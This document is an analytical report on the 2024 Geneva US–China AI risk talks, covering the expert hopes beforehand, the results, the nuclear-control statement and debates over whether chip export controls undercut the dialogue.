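# Expert assessments and criticisms of the Geneva US–China AI dialogue

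## The Geneva meeting and what experts hoped for beforehand

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met for about seven hours in a Geneva hotel for their governments' first talks devoted to the risks of artificial intelligence. The Geneva dialogue produced no agreement or joint statement, and no second round followed for two years. Interest in it revived in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official AI talks after what the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called a two-year freeze. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the two sides had set a round for November.

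### From Woodside to Geneva

The idea for the Geneva meeting came from a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. They agreed, among other things, that their governments should talk about AI. Chinese documents call this meeting the San Francisco summit. Each government then issued a readout, a short public summary of a closed meeting. Each side writes its own without needing the other's consent, so two readouts of one conversation can differ a good deal.

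Washington and Beijing described the purpose of the AI talks differently in their accounts of the 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two presidents agreed that officials should meet to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI talks among several areas for more dialogue and cooperation, alongside a working group on narcotics.

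In the same Chinese readout, Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". The relevant export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department released the first set on 7 October 2022 and a tighter one on 17 October 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022). According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Bureau tightened the rules because it had concluded that China could still buy chips that trained AI models almost as well as the best ones. The tighter rules came out less than a month before the two presidents agreed at Woodside to talk about AI.

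Experts outside government had been discussing the subject for longer. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II talks bring together people outside government, many of them former officials who still know their successors. Hass and Edelman explain in *From Geneva* (2026) that these talks are useful because participants can try out ideas that both governments remain free to disown. One American participant told DefenseScoop, in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), that AI would probably not have reached the Woodside agenda without such meetings, because officials needed to feel comfortable with a complicated topic before recommending it to a president. The claim is hard to check and comes from an anonymous source with an interest in the talks, but the reasoning is plausible enough.

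The United States and China took six months to fix a date. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the meeting that spring, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). US officials said the two sides had also held a series of discussions about the agenda and goals. In April, Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing to go ahead, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral.

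### What officials said to expect

Four days before the meeting, US officials tried to lower expectations in a telephone briefing for the press. They said they wanted an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI and a chance for each side to state its concerns directly, not a joint statement or "deliverables", meaning concrete results to announce. They planned to cover the risks of advanced systems, each country's domestic rules, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) has the fullest account of the call.

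American officials were firmer about what they would not discuss, ruling out joint research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, and technical collaboration of any kind. American technology protection policies, which include the chip rules, were "not up for negotiation", an official said in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Election interference was not specifically on the agenda. Asked whether the two sides would forswear AI control of nuclear arsenals, an official declined to prejudge anything, a cautious answer given that the State Department had been urging China and Russia to match the American declaration on this point. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* records that Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, had called the commitment an extremely important norm less than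 two weeks earlier.

China's Foreign Ministry announced a shorter agenda, covering the technological risks of AI and global governance, according to Keaten's (2024) Associated Press report, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. In *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, Capelouto (2024) quoted a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who thought Beijing mainly wanted to be seen as a responsible power with a leading part in international governance. If so, simply holding the meeting served much of China's purpose, and neither side needed an agreement. In Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, however, an American official described the talks as groundwork whose results would shape later rounds.

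### Who came, and what each government reported

Roughly nine officials sat on each side, according to The Japan Times. The two readouts agree on the agencies.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
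| Agencies | White House (including the National Security Council), State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the state economic planner); Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator); Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

Neither list includes a defence ministry, although several experts had wanted the talks to begin with military AI. China's chair was a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, while both American chairs held technology posts. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) later called this pairing a mismatch. The agencies were less mismatched than the chairs, since China also sent officials from the bodies that regulate its internet and oversee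 its science and industry.

The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" in its readout. It said the two sides described their approaches to AI safety and risk management. The Americans spoke of AI's benefits for sustainable development and the need for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The White House said it wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition responsibly.

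Yang's department published the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. The readout described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. China said it supported a leading role for the United Nations in governing AI and would work with others, including the United States, towards widely accepted standards. It also said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure on AI. The ministry added that both sides recognised AI's opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

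The White House readout included the American complaint about misuse but not China's protest over restrictions, and the Chinese ministry's readout did the reverse. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, pointed out that the Americans did not explain what misuse they meant. Neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons, although The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war set off by a computer. Neither government named a date for another round.

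A month later, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported two further details that had been omitted, that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and that they proposed joint AI research and development projects. The article gives no source, but its account fits the protest in the Chinese readout and the word "cooperation" in the Woodside one. If the account is right, Beijing made the same two requests in Geneva that American officials had publicly refused the Friday before.

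### What experts had asked for

By then several specialists had published advice on how to use the new channel. The most detailed was *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings in January 2024 and written by Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, and Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China. They began by pointing out that "AI" in US–China conversations could mean self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition, ChatGPT or the end of humanity, and that officials who did not choose among these would have nothing definite to work on. They proposed three groups of issues.

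Webster and Hass put military uses first. Both armed forces already used forms of AI in autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis, so a promise to give up the technology was unrealistic. The governments could instead work towards common expectations, for example about how rigorously each tests an AI-enabled system before fielding it. They could also seek an early shared understanding that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. Webster and Hass wanted an early result because they thought the political opportunity might pass, and because it would give both sides a reason to keep putting effort into the dialogue.

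The second group concerned positive cooperation. Joint work on climate or disease needs shared data, and each government fears what the other might do with its satellite imagery or its citizens' genomes. Developers can use techniques that train a model on data without revealing the sensitive parts to them, but neither government will rely on these techniques until it trusts them. Experts from both countries could therefore write data-sharing standards for both governments to vet, beginning with a few sectors. They could do similar work on labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, which achieve little if only one country adopts them.

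The third was discipline about the agenda. Webster and Hass expected China to bring up export controls and the United States to bring up Chinese domestic surveillance. They thought trying to settle the chip rules in this forum was a nonstarter because the Biden administration would not change them, and that American condemnation of surveillance, "however justified", would achieve nothing. Without common objectives, they warned, the dialogue would become one more place for the ritual airing of grievances. Such discipline was a lot to ask, especially of Beijing, since access to chips limits the size of the models Chinese companies can train, and Xi had complained about the controls directly to Biden two months earlier.

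*A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published in late April by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets a looser standard. It says the two sides could not avoid these complaints entirely but should keep them from taking up the whole conversation. Judging the meeting by that standard requires knowing how much of the seven hours was spent discussing chips, which neither government gave in its readout.

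CNAS considered regular, repeated contact more important than any single topic and expected it to be the hardest thing to secure. It suggested that the two countries build on the Bletchley Declaration, which both had signed at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, by sharing standards and procedures for testing AI systems. Most of that work is civilian, which would make the talks franker. The full text in The Diplomat also proposes agreeing on procedures for when a drone stops communicating while both navies are in the area, as they often are in the Western Pacific. It also raises the question of how one country could report an AI safety incident in a way the other would believe. Track II participants had already encountered this problem in a role-play, which one of them described to DefenseScoop. A faulty algorithm caused a weapon to kill another country's pilot, and the players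 concluded that nobody would accept that explanation in a tense moment.

Hass returned to the subject in April with Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They wrote on behalf of a Track II group that Brookings had run with Tsinghua University in Beijing for five years. Its members had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also begun a glossary comparing how the two governments define terms such as "autonomy" and "lethality". Hass and Kahl wanted officials to discuss unintended military escalation first, then dangers both countries face: AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and AI help with making dangerous pathogens. They also raised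 deepfakes, asking which channel a government should use to clarify intentions when a fake video from one country starts to circulate in the other. In an earlier article for The Diplomat, *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024), Heslop and Keep proposed starting with AI tools that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, arguing that neither government wants such groups to have them.

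Nearly all of this advice mentioned the nuclear pledge, but the experts disagreed about how hard it would be to secure. On the day of the meeting, Paul Scharre of CNAS told Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that strict human control over nuclear weapons was "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. Scharre noted that the United States had made such a pledge in 2022 and China's military had not. The CNAS blueprint describes the same topic as "more fraught", though it also notes that China had spoken at the United Nations of the need for human control. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024, six months after Geneva. Looking back on that statement, Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, wrote that nothing is low-hanging fruit in dealings with the Chinese government. Sullivan had a reason to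 present the statement as difficult to achieve, but had also been closer to the negotiations than Scharre.

No single day of talks could have met all of these hopes, and the American officials had promised to meet hardly any of them. What people asked of the dialogue in advance comes down to six questions:

- Did each side tell the other directly what worried it about AI, and did that prepare the way for later rounds? (US officials)
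- Did the delegates keep chips, surveillance and other standing complaints from taking over? (Webster and Hass; CNAS)
- Did the governments agree that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons? (Webster and Hass; CNAS; Scharre)
- Did contact become regular? (CNAS)
- Did practical joint work begin, on testing standards, content labels or procedures for stray drones? (Webster and Hass; CNAS)
- Did the two sides take up dangers they share, such as attacks on infrastructure and AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons? (Hass and Kahl; Heslop and Keep)

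## Whether the talks achieved anything

Early assessments of the Geneva dialogue were mild, partly because officials had promised little. Harsher judgments came two years later, from people arguing over how Trump and Xi should restart the talks.

### The case for the channel

Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, set out the favourable case a week after the meeting. Relations had been tense for months, so Harjani thought it a good sign that mid-level officials had met at all, even if they only shared their views. The meeting also set a precedent, and the two biggest AI powers would need somewhere to talk as international efforts to regulate the technology picked up. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Harjani added that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks, which is more or less what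 happened.

In Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington similarly thought that opening a channel on a subject the two countries will have to coordinate on for a long time was "ground enough" to call the meeting constructive. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told the same reporters that such talks help each side state its security concerns clearly, which reduces misjudgments. The article appeared in China Daily, a state-run newspaper, and Beijing had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success. But the claim is a small one, and nobody disputes that the two governments had now held their first official talks on AI risk.

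A more ambitious argument is that the talks can help Washington understand China's approach to AI. On the day of the meeting, American technology experts told the Associated Press that it might offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking, since Chinese officials say little about AI in public. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made the same case for new talks in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). She said dialogue is how Americans "get visibility" into where China is going with AI and where it is failing. She also asked whether the United States wanted to lose its chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Stating that aim publicly would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to send delegates who reveal little.

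Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that Americans cannot take Chinese officials' word for it when they say they take a risk "very seriously". Over the course of a discussion, though, it often becomes obvious whether the other side has really thought about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan wants the talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding and does not expect them to build trust in its intentions.

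Sheehan was writing about future talks, but his test also applies to Geneva, where the Americans did learn something, though not what they had hoped to hear. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In the same report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan said that the Chinese had regarded talk of misalignment and loss of control as rather abstract, and that they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

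The value of this depends on whether the Chinese delegates were saying what their government believed. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in general intelligence, or as ignorant of its dangers, as it claims. He points out that leading Chinese AI laboratories have been vocal about how much a shortage of computing power holds them back. Remler and the national security adviser of the same administration therefore read China's attitude differently, and seven hours of talks evidently did not settle the question.

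### No second round

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, told the Associated Press at the time that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued (quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*).

The Geneva talks achieved nothing for more than two years. On 24 September 2026, 28 months after Geneva, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later Xinhua reported that they had also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The round planned for November was still to come on the 17th, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

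It is harder to say how much the meeting itself was to blame for the gap. Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva. China-US Focus reported that Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said in June 2024 that Washington wanted to continue the dialogue. No second round took place before Biden left. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the talks, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

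Sullivan is hardly a neutral witness on the Trump administration, but Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) described much the same mood to the newspaper in May 2026, saying that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Mehta was talking about Washington that spring and did not assess the Geneva talks. According to the newspaper, the administration changed its mind because of alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. The silence from January 2025 onwards therefore probably reflects the new administration's priorities more than anything the delegates did in 2024, though the talks might have been harder to drop if the Geneva meeting had produced results.

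Later critics are less forgiving. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the dialogue "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Singer, who works with Sheehan at Carnegie and convenes Track II talks between American and Chinese AI experts, was arguing for another attempt. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in conversation with Edelman. Even Sullivan, who thinks holding the meeting was an important step, concedes that it had no significant results. He maintains that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work, but he does not name them. Neither government listed any in its readout, which makes this the hardest of the claimed benefits to believe.

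Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who heads the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, said the ultimate measure was whether the United States innovated faster, so that it and its allies set the rules for AI. By that measure, what the delegates did in Geneva hardly matters. The institute's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) carries her remarks in an extract from a Foreign Policy article.

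### Diplomats and technical experts

The usual explanation for the poor result is that the two delegations were mismatched. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the most serious shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. Singer gives nearly the same account, describing the Chinese delegates as foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

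*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that Beijing greatly limited the substance of the talks by sending non-technical people from its Foreign Ministry. In a separate account, MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch for the discussion veering into politics and trade.

These accounts, as worded, do not match the official list of attendees. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names six Chinese bodies, of which only the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office deal mainly in diplomacy. Officials from the other four, which include the science ministry and the internet regulator, had plenty to discuss besides chips. Sheehan credits China's regulators with the most extensive and detailed AI rules in the world, including mandatory registration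 and testing of models.

The explanation could still be partly right despite the list. Neither government named any Chinese delegate except the chair, Yang Tao, and a science ministry can send an engineer or someone from its international office. About nine officials came from six bodies, so most agencies can have sent only one or two people. A diplomat led the delegation, and diplomats may have done most of the talking, which is a weaker claim than "China sent diplomats" but a believable one.

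The American half of the story has a similar problem. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the delegation, held policy posts, and so did Remler. The other delegates may well have included technical specialists, but McGuire is the main public source for that. The Americans also brought officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so the Chinese delegates could raise any complaints about chips directly with the department responsible.

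The four accounts agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because they may not be independent. All of them date from the months around the Beijing summit of May 2026, when their authors were advising on the next round, and none gives a source for what happened in the room. McGuire's job gave him access to what the delegation reported, although he does not say whether he went to Geneva. He also wants tighter chip controls, and his account of the talks supports that case. Singer may have heard about the meeting from participants in his Track II talks, some of them Chinese, but he does not say so. R Street wrongly dates the talks to 2023, which suggests limited knowledge of them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire's article on other points, so their account of the meeting may come partly from his.

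The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times are better witnesses to what the Chinese delegates did. China's readout includes a protest against American restrictions, which also confirms that the subject came up. But the newspaper does not give the four attendees' names or nationalities, and it reports nothing from them about anyone's technical credentials. Their accounts support the claim that the Chinese side steered the talks towards chips, but they give much weaker support to the claim that this happened because Beijing sent the wrong kind of official.

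In the conversation with Edelman, Hass instead blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Singer similarly writes that the two sides expected to have different conversations. The Biden administration had discussed the agenda with Beijing for months, so Hass's complaint must be that those discussions failed to produce a shared one. The complaint is fair, but preparation is of limited use when one government wants to talk about chips and the other has publicly ruled out negotiating over them.

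Sullivan offered a more fundamental explanation, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and that they felt much less urgency about AI than Washington did. McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. If either is right, the delegation's make-up resulted from what Beijing wanted from the meeting, and sending engineers with the same instructions would have changed little. This seems the more convincing account, because it explains both the delegates' complaints about chips and their lack of interest in extreme risks. But it relies entirely on American readings of Chinese motives. Zhu, by contrast, told China Daily that American "suppression and containment" had made dialogue on AI more difficult.

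MacCarthy and Schonander also claim that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", which the record does not support. Han (2024) reports in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that American officials had planned to discuss, among other things, how each country defines "risk" and "safety". Neither readout mentions military AI, and no defence ministry was on the list of participants. The delegates' shared worry about an accidental nuclear war suggests that military matters came up, but not that they were the focus.

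### The nuclear statement

The strongest candidate for a result came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out everything that leads up to that decision, such as the use of software to warn of an incoming attack or recommend targets. It also doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance. The Los Angeles Times overstated the statement's scope by reporting that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, considers such a total ban unrealistic, according to aisafetychina.

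That newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, writes that the May dialogue "produced" the agreement. The American readout from Lima gives this some support, because the White House introduced the passage on AI as building on a candid and constructive dialogue. But the readout also cited the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and diplomats make such acknowledgements freely.

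The dates are evidence against Concordia's version. Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiations that ended in Lima must have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, roughly six months before the Geneva talks. The Geneva talks also don't seem to have settled the matter. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had declined that autumn to join a declaration in Seoul against the use of AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside and had it now, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

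The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards such a statement. It also noted that Beijing put the line last in the main body of its own summary. This evidence suggests that the agreement did not originate in Geneva, though the talks there may have helped as one stage in a negotiation already under way.

Sullivan said in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he did not claim that the statement had averted an immediate danger. He saw a long-term risk in two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing in either field, and he thought a basic principle was a place to start. The best reason to think China gave something up is his later argument that the statement was awkward for Beijing, because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies and China was now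 visibly departing from its partner's position.

MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that either side gave anything up. They think each government already considered it wise to keep humans in charge, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They see this as a strength, since later talks could produce similar understandings without any bargaining.

McGuire agrees that the statement was sensible and important but says it is not a model for harder agreements. An agreement on AI safety would probably have to limit what China can develop, and he thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept that. Even among military uses, he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he sees no other capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

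McGuire is persuasive about agreements that would slow a country down, since the nuclear statement slowed neither country. His argument is weaker against more modest agreements. He himself says that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models that could help terrorists build biological weapons, and an understanding on that would not require either military to give up anything it wants. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is similarly modest, because it doesn't limit the models either country may build. It therefore doesn't contradict McGuire's main point, but it means the two governments have now agreed on something about AI besides nuclear weapons.

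## Whether export controls undercut the talks

People who blame American export controls for the poor result in Geneva may mean that complaints about chips took up the meeting's time, that the controls made China less willing to cooperate on AI safety, or that China came mainly to get the controls lifted. These claims need different evidence and lead to different advice. For example, a stricter agenda would help if complaints about chips had left no time for other topics, but not if China had become less willing to cooperate.

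### Time and willingness

Chips came up early in Geneva, according to the attendees in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, but no published account gives the length of the discussion. The Chinese readout, which Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) follows closely, has one sentence protesting American restrictions, after longer passages on AI risks and the role of the United Nations. But the readout may not reflect how much time the protest took, and even a brief protest could have damaged the talks.

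Two Chinese scholars told the same state-run newspaper that American policy was doing wider damage. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University said that Washington tends to weaponise AI to keep its advantage and hold China back. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences attributed the strict controls to an American habit of treating AI as a field of strategic competition, and did not expect hardliners to change. The newspaper added that the Biden administration was reportedly planning that month to restrict access to the most advanced AI models as well. But Lü also said that China still hoped to cooperate, which suggests that the controls had not destroyed its willingness to do so.

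The order of events is a rough test of whether the controls undercut the talks. In spring 2026, McGuire reviewed the Trump administration's changes to the controls on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) covers the Beijing summit that May.

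| Date | Export controls | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter rules on 17 October | Biden and Xi agree on 15 November to hold talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Both sets of rules in force | Geneva dialogue |
| 16 November 2024 | Both sets still in force | Nuclear statement |
| 2 December 2024 | Commerce Department tightens the rules again, adding the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | None |
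| April–July 2025 | Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then reverses itself | None |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200; the rule follows in January | None |
| 13–15 May 2026 | About ten Chinese companies reportedly have approval to buy H200s; Nvidia has delivered none | Trump and Xi agree to resume talks |

China attended the Geneva talks and later endorsed the nuclear statement while the export controls were in force. Work on that statement began no later than a month or so after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. So the controls did not make cooperation impossible, at least on a principle that required little of either government. They may still have made Beijing less forthcoming on harder subjects, but nobody can observe what it would have offered without them.

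The timing of events in 2026 doesn't show that easing chip controls secured the talks. Washington approved H200 sales in January, and in May the two presidents agreed to hold talks. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said that Trump eased the controls because he wanted to calm the trade war as fast as possible once China pushed back hard. If so, the chip sales and the new talks may both have resulted from a general easing of tensions. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which arose between the two dates, may also have played a part. How much the leaders discussed chips is also unclear. The US trade representative said that the controls were not a major topic at the summit, while Trump told reporters first that the subject hadn't come up and then that it had. The long silence of 2025 is also weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, because the Trump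 administration had itself shown little interest in talks.

Chinese work on AI safety also grew during these years, with most of the controls still in place. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the results similar to his company's. Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 came back convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. A laboratory's research is not government policy, but this evidence suggests that the controls did not put China off AI safety altogether.

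### China's reasons for attending

McGuire and Singer both say the Chinese side wanted the export controls lifted. It probably did, but that may not have been its main reason for coming, since the Americans had already ruled out negotiating over the controls. The delegates may have hoped to change some minds, or Beijing may have wanted the standing that comes with taking part.

The H200 sales also complicate the view that the Chinese government mainly wanted American chips. By May 2026, each approved customer could buy up to 75,000, but Chinese companies had not taken delivery. The January rule requires that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University, this raises Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors, and buying on those terms would also mean accepting Washington's authority over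 the supply. Trump said the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips.

Beijing seems to object to depending on American permission at least as much as to the chip shortage itself, and a few export licences would not end that dependence. Chips still matter a good deal to China's approach to the talks. The Fudan analysis calls them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which suggests that Chinese officials will keep raising them whether or not they are on the agenda.

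### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

McGuire's core argument is that if China treats safety talks as a way to catch up, Washington must convince Beijing that it cannot catch up. He sees three options for the United States. It could loosen the controls, let China draw level, and hope that China keeps its promises and does not use its new abilities against American security. It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which McGuire calls the only responsible choice, by closing every loophole in the controls while holding a dialogue confined to safety.

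He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. He says China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year, so it relies heavily on American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents through the cloud. If the gap were wide and growing, he argues, Beijing would see American AI as a serious danger. It would then have a reason to accept limits on both countries, and it would keep to them for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating.

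Eight months is near the high end of the estimates from 2026. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, put the gap at six months in an interview with The Wire China and at three to six on the podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke in January of "a matter of months". Stanford University's AI Index found that in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Mark Esposito, in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, cites Stanford's researchers as concluding that the gap had effectively closed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a score on one date does not show how many months the weaker side needs to catch up, and users comparing answers may not notice a difference that matters a lot in hacking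 or research.

The figure for computing power compares the two countries. On the podcast McGuire separately estimated that one Chinese company, Huawei, would make about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both figures cover only production, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese developers get by other means. McGuire concedes that the loopholes are large, and he told Mallaby that a Chinese company could legally train its next model entirely on an American cloud service. The longer lead he forecasts therefore depends on controls that no administration has yet imposed.

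McGuire doubts that a friendlier approach would work because of China's record on arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that an American who raised US–Soviet nuclear coordination in Beijing heard that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire adds that China never had anything like the Cuban crisis, after which Washington and Moscow took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after the treaty's creation. McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, but he names none that it broke.

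Some of this evidence counts against McGuire's remedy. If Chinese strategists think the Soviet Union ruined itself by making concessions to a stronger rival, a wider gap could easily make them more suspicious of American proposals. Esposito similarly argues that safety talks look like delaying tactics to a side that believes it is falling behind. Sullivan described the Chinese attitude around Geneva in roughly those terms, at a time when China was behind. McGuire could answer that the gap in 2024 was too small to change Beijing's calculations. He may be right, but the United States could find out only by widening the gap, and by then any harm to Chinese cooperation would already be done.

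### Anthropic's memo and Triolo's reply

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo the AI company published during the Beijing summit, makes a similar case with a different emphasis. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten the controls and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by harvesting their answers, a practice known as distillation. It thinks these steps could secure an American lead of twelve to twenty-four months. It argues that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models without proper safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Its argument needs careful scrutiny because it competes with the companies it wants to hold back, but that conflict of interest isn't a reason to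 dismiss it.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper engagement on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial". In a post quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". His objection is partly to the tone, and Washington could in principle tighten the controls without making the accusations.

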